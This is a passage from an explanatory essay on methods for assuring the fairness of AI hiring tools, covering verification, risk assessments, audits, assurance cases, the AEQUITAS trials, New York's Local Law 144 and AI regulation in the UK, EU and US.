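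Formal verification provides the most certainty, but usually about the narrowest claim. Suppose a tool calculates a score as 5 × test result + 2 × years of experience − 3 × years of career break. Gender isn't in the formula, so a one-line proof shows that changing only an applicant's gender never changes the score, for any possible applicant. A swap test like the one Hauer and colleagues describe covers only the applications that testers try, and even 3,000 swaps without a changed decision would show only that the rate of changes is probably below 1 in 1,000. But the proof doesn't address the penalty for career breaks, which takes nine points from a woman who spent three years at home with a child. A risk assessment might have identified that problem before anyone wrote the formula.

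Risk assessments also have weaknesses. Burr and colleagues point out that assessors may overlook hazards, that new hazards appear as systems change, and that teams often pay little attention to systems labelled low-risk. Several low risks can combine into a high one, as they do for the two hiring tools with ratios of 0.85.

The result of a compliance audit depends on the auditor's skill and effort, even though comparing records with written rules looks more objective. The city and the Comptroller reached very different results from the same published audits.

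### Putting the results into one argument

An assurance case shows what the result of each of these methods is supposed to prove. It can't replace any of them, because it contains no measurements of its own. The Alan Turing Institute and University of York list as a benefit of TEA that its structure lets a team bring together evidence from different sources, such as model cards and international standards.

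Several methods could help support a top claim that qualified applicants to one employer have about the same chance of an interview, whatever their sex or ethnicity. The risk and impact assessments could support a claim that the team has identified the main ways the tool might disadvantage someone. Performance tests could support a claim that wrongful-rejection rates differ by no more than an agreed amount. A bias audit of the employer's own applicants, using its actual cut-off, would show whether the shortlists match the predictions from the tests. A conformity assessment could support a claim that the vendor's product met its requirements when the employer bought it. If the case relies on recruiters to read the applications that the tool ranks low, a compliance audit could establish whether they do.

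Writing the argument down would also have exposed several of the problems in New York. An impact ratio supports a claim about an employer only with a warrant that the data come from that employer, the cut-off is the one actually used, and few applicants are missing. Pooled data, median scores and unknown applicants are defeaters for that warrant. Of these, a published table shows only the number of unknown applicants, which readers have to interpret for themselves.

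Several methods can still share one weakness. If recruiters have underrated minority applicants for years, their records will skew the performance test, the conformity assessment and any forecast based on past hiring in the same way. Interviewing a random sample of the people the tool rejected would add more than another test on the same records.

### AEQUITAS: six combinations of methods

The European research project AEQUITAS has tried combining methods. Its *Use Cases Overview* describes six trials: two in recruitment, two in health care, one in education and one concerning child neglect. The teams used structured assessments to turn legal and ethical demands into requirements, modelled how information passes between data, software and people, and measured fairness in a controlled test environment before and after trying to reduce bias.

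The trial on child neglect is the best argument for using more than one method. A hospital wanted help identifying neglected children. The team first applied an assessment designed to detect prohibited social scoring, and decided against an obvious product, a model that predicts which families are a risk. Instead, it used a language model to extract rules from clinical manuals and built a tool that gives staff explainable guidance. A bias audit could not have led to this decision, because an auditor can compare a model's predictions across groups only once the model exists.

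In the education trial, the team used a readiness assessment, a fundamental rights impact assessment and a new measure called conditional demographic disparity to assess a model that predicts students' performance. This measure compares groups after adjusting for social and economic circumstances. Like the comparison of job applicants with similar grades, it needs a warrant, since poverty may be part of the unfairness.

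The health trials used synthetic data, generated by software to resemble real data, to make up for missing groups, such as patients with darker skin in a collection of skin images. AEQUITAS reports that this reduced gaps between groups, but that the gains levelled off when a minority made up less than about 5% of the dataset. Below that level there may be too few real examples for the software to imitate. Stress tests with very unbalanced data revealed this limit, whereas a performance test alone might have suggested that synthetic data had solved the problem.

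AEQUITAS overstates its results when it calls them "empirical proof" that fair and legally aligned AI is achievable. The project assessed its own framework, and its overview of the trials gives no figures for the improvements. The trials also used different combinations of methods on different problems, so nobody can tell which method made the difference, or whether one would have done nearly as well as three. The trials do show that teams can combine these methods and that doing so can change what the teams build.

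### Why fixed lists of measures fit AI badly

The AEQUITAS teams chose their methods to suit the problem. Burr and colleagues defend this kind of freedom, and their two medical cases divide fairness differently. They call the variety of approaches to assurance "an important feature (rather than a bug)" and think a healthy system of assurance depends on many methods, processes and organisations.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives a more technical reason, based on machinery safety. In rough outline, engineers following existing safety standards rate how dangerous a failure would be and use the rating to assign a Safety Integrity Level from 1 to 4. They then look up that level in a table of measures for each step of software development and apply a suitable combination. An inspector can check that they followed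 this procedure.

These tables assume that programmers write software line by line, but developing a machine-learning model involves different steps and different faults. Adler and Klaes doubt that new tables for AI would work, because the standards never specify how effective the software measures have to be. Without that, nobody can show that a new measure for AI is as good as an old one for ordinary code. Machine-learning models also can't meet the failure probabilities that the standards do specify. At the highest level, a safety function should fail at most once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, but Adler and Klaes put the error rate of models for common classification tasks at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000.

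A table of measures also leaves the argument for safety implicit. Its writer had reasons to think the measures were enough, but an inspector sees only the measures. This becomes a problem when the reasons stop applying. An older mobile robot might simply stop when something blocks its path, while a newer one may try to steer round a person and has to predict where that person will go. If it detects people with an infrared camera, its safety depends on their clothing not hiding their body heat. A table written for simple emergency stops would not lead anyone to check clothing, but an assurance case would list the assumption, and a factory could then restrict what its workers wear.

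Local Law 144 also relies on an implicit argument that a tool with similar selection rates for each group is probably not biased. This is reasonable when an employer uses one tool to make yes-or-no decisions about applicants it knows a lot about. The argument fails when the tool ranks applicants, the data is pooled, and there are many applicants the employer knows little about, but the law requires the same calculation in both cases.

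### Fixing the top claim and leaving the details open

In an article published by KAN, Adler and Klaes conclude that regulation should concentrate on the claims that are essential for safety, which are usually at the top of an assurance case. Requirements lower down may be irrelevant to a particular product, rule out better solutions or cause needless expense. Their proposal extends easily to fairness.

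Local Law 144 does roughly the reverse, specifying a detail, the impact ratio, without requiring any claim about fairness. A law on the German model might require employers to show that a tool doesn't put qualified applicants at an unjustified disadvantage because of their sex or ethnicity. An employer that ranks applicants could then report results at the cut-off it actually uses, and one with many applicants of unknown sex or ethnicity could run a survey to fill in the missing data. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.6 would have to explain or correct it.

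But this would require much more of regulators. The city's officials missed most of the potential problems in 32 short documents with prescribed content, and judging 32 different arguments would have been far harder. A vague top claim would also let employers argue almost anything, because fairness has no settled definition. A regulator would therefore do better to fix the top claim and a few figures that every employer must report, and leave the rest of the argument open. The figures would give inspectors a starting point, and the top claim would stop employers from treating the figures as all they have to do.

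### Three costs of letting people choose

Freedom to choose methods makes results hard to compare. One vendor may report an impact ratio of 0.85, another a gap of four percentage points in wrongful rejections, and a third an overall accuracy of 98%. An employer can't tell from these figures which tool is fairest. This is a strong argument for a fixed procedure, but New York prescribed a formula and the results still weren't comparable, because so much else was left to the auditor. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 by definition, yet 54% of the audits contained one that did, because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. And 86% of the audits omitted the required date on which the employer began using the tool.

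Teams can also choose the method that makes their tool look fairest. Gerchick and colleagues mention the term "discrimination-hacking" for selecting data or models until the fairness figures look good. Suppose an unfair tool has a 30% chance of looking acceptable under any one method. If the results are independent, a team that tries five methods and reports the best has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding at least one that the tool passes. Local Law 144 allows some of this despite its fixed formula, since an employer may limit the data to one region or period if it explains why. As with Hauer and colleagues' thresholds, the team should choose its methods before seeing the results, and it should have to publish every result.

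Separate audits also duplicate work. A vendor with 50 customers might face 50 audits of the same tool, each asking for the same documents. If each audit takes ten days, seven on the tool itself and three on how the employer uses it, the total is 500 days. Sharing the work on the tool would reduce that to 7 + 50 × 3 = 157 days. Adler and Klaes describe assurance cases built from modules for this purpose. A supplier makes a case for its component and states its assumptions, and the manufacturer checks those assumptions and builds its own case on top. However, a mistake in the shared part would affect all 50 customers. A full assurance case is expensive even without duplication, so the Alan Turing Institute and University of York suggest a lighter version for projects that don't need a full one.

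### What standards can and can't do

Defenders of variety reply that people can use different methods and still share a vocabulary. As Burr and colleagues summarise it, standards provide common terms, procedures and benchmarks, and without them "we have advice, not assurance". The main standard for assurance cases is the ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 series, which has separate parts on vocabulary, the content of an assurance case, integrity levels and the system's life cycle. Its definition of an assurance case includes explicit assumptions, so a reader can look for them in any assurance case, whatever methods it uses.

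Standards could have prevented some of the confusion in New York without defining what is fair. They could specify which group to compare with, how to report unknown applicants and what counts as usable test data. Gerchick and colleagues recommend similar changes for future laws, including a central public collection of audits, a standard machine-readable format, and a ban on overwriting old results. Some employers or auditors had posted each new audit at the same web address as the previous one, so the old one disappeared. Accreditation, in which an outside body vouches for auditors' competence and impartiality, would also help.

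But a common format doesn't make the content adequate. KAN's article notes that AMLAS, York's method for machine-learning components, describes how to structure a safety argument without defining what "sufficiently safe" means. Two fairness cases could both follow ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 perfectly even if one accepted a gap between groups ten times as large as the other did. If standards committees set a limit themselves, largely technical bodies would be making a political decision. Industry can also shape the definitions. Groves and others, cited by Gerchick and colleagues, found that lobbying had influenced which tools Local Law 144 covers. A shared vocabulary therefore answers much of the objection about comparability and some of the one about duplicated work, but it does little to stop a team from picking its method after seeing the results.

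### The law at the end of 2026

British policy favours using a variety of methods. In a March 2023 paper, the government set out five principles for AI in every sector, including fairness, and left existing regulators to apply them with the help of assurance methods and technical standards. The government also publishes a collection of assurance techniques, which includes TEA. *Annexe 5*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, recommends assurance cases for organising the explanation of how a team built and governed an AI system. It suggests giving the people affected by a decision a short summary and keeping sensitive evidence in a store that only auditors and overseers can open. The ICO is reviewing this guidance because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, so its advice may change.

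The European Union relies more on fixed requirements. Its AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market, and most recruitment software counts as high-risk. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). AEQUITAS presents its trials partly as preparation for these assessments, because the trials leave a record of datasets, bias reports and fairness measurements. A company could use the same record in an assurance case. The delay gives companies time to find gaps, but applicants will wait longer for the protection.

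US states and cities are making their own rules. In July 2026, Illinois passed the first state law requiring large developers of frontier AI to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law applies to the companies whose risk reports and safety cases were discussed earlier, not to employers. The Washington Legal Foundation reports that Illinois has postponed separate draft rules on telling workers and applicants about AI in employment.

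New York's experience suggests that it matters what auditors in Illinois examine. If they only do a compliance audit, checking that a developer has followed its own safety framework, a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. It also matters whether anyone checks the auditors, since New York's random test scores came from independent auditors too.
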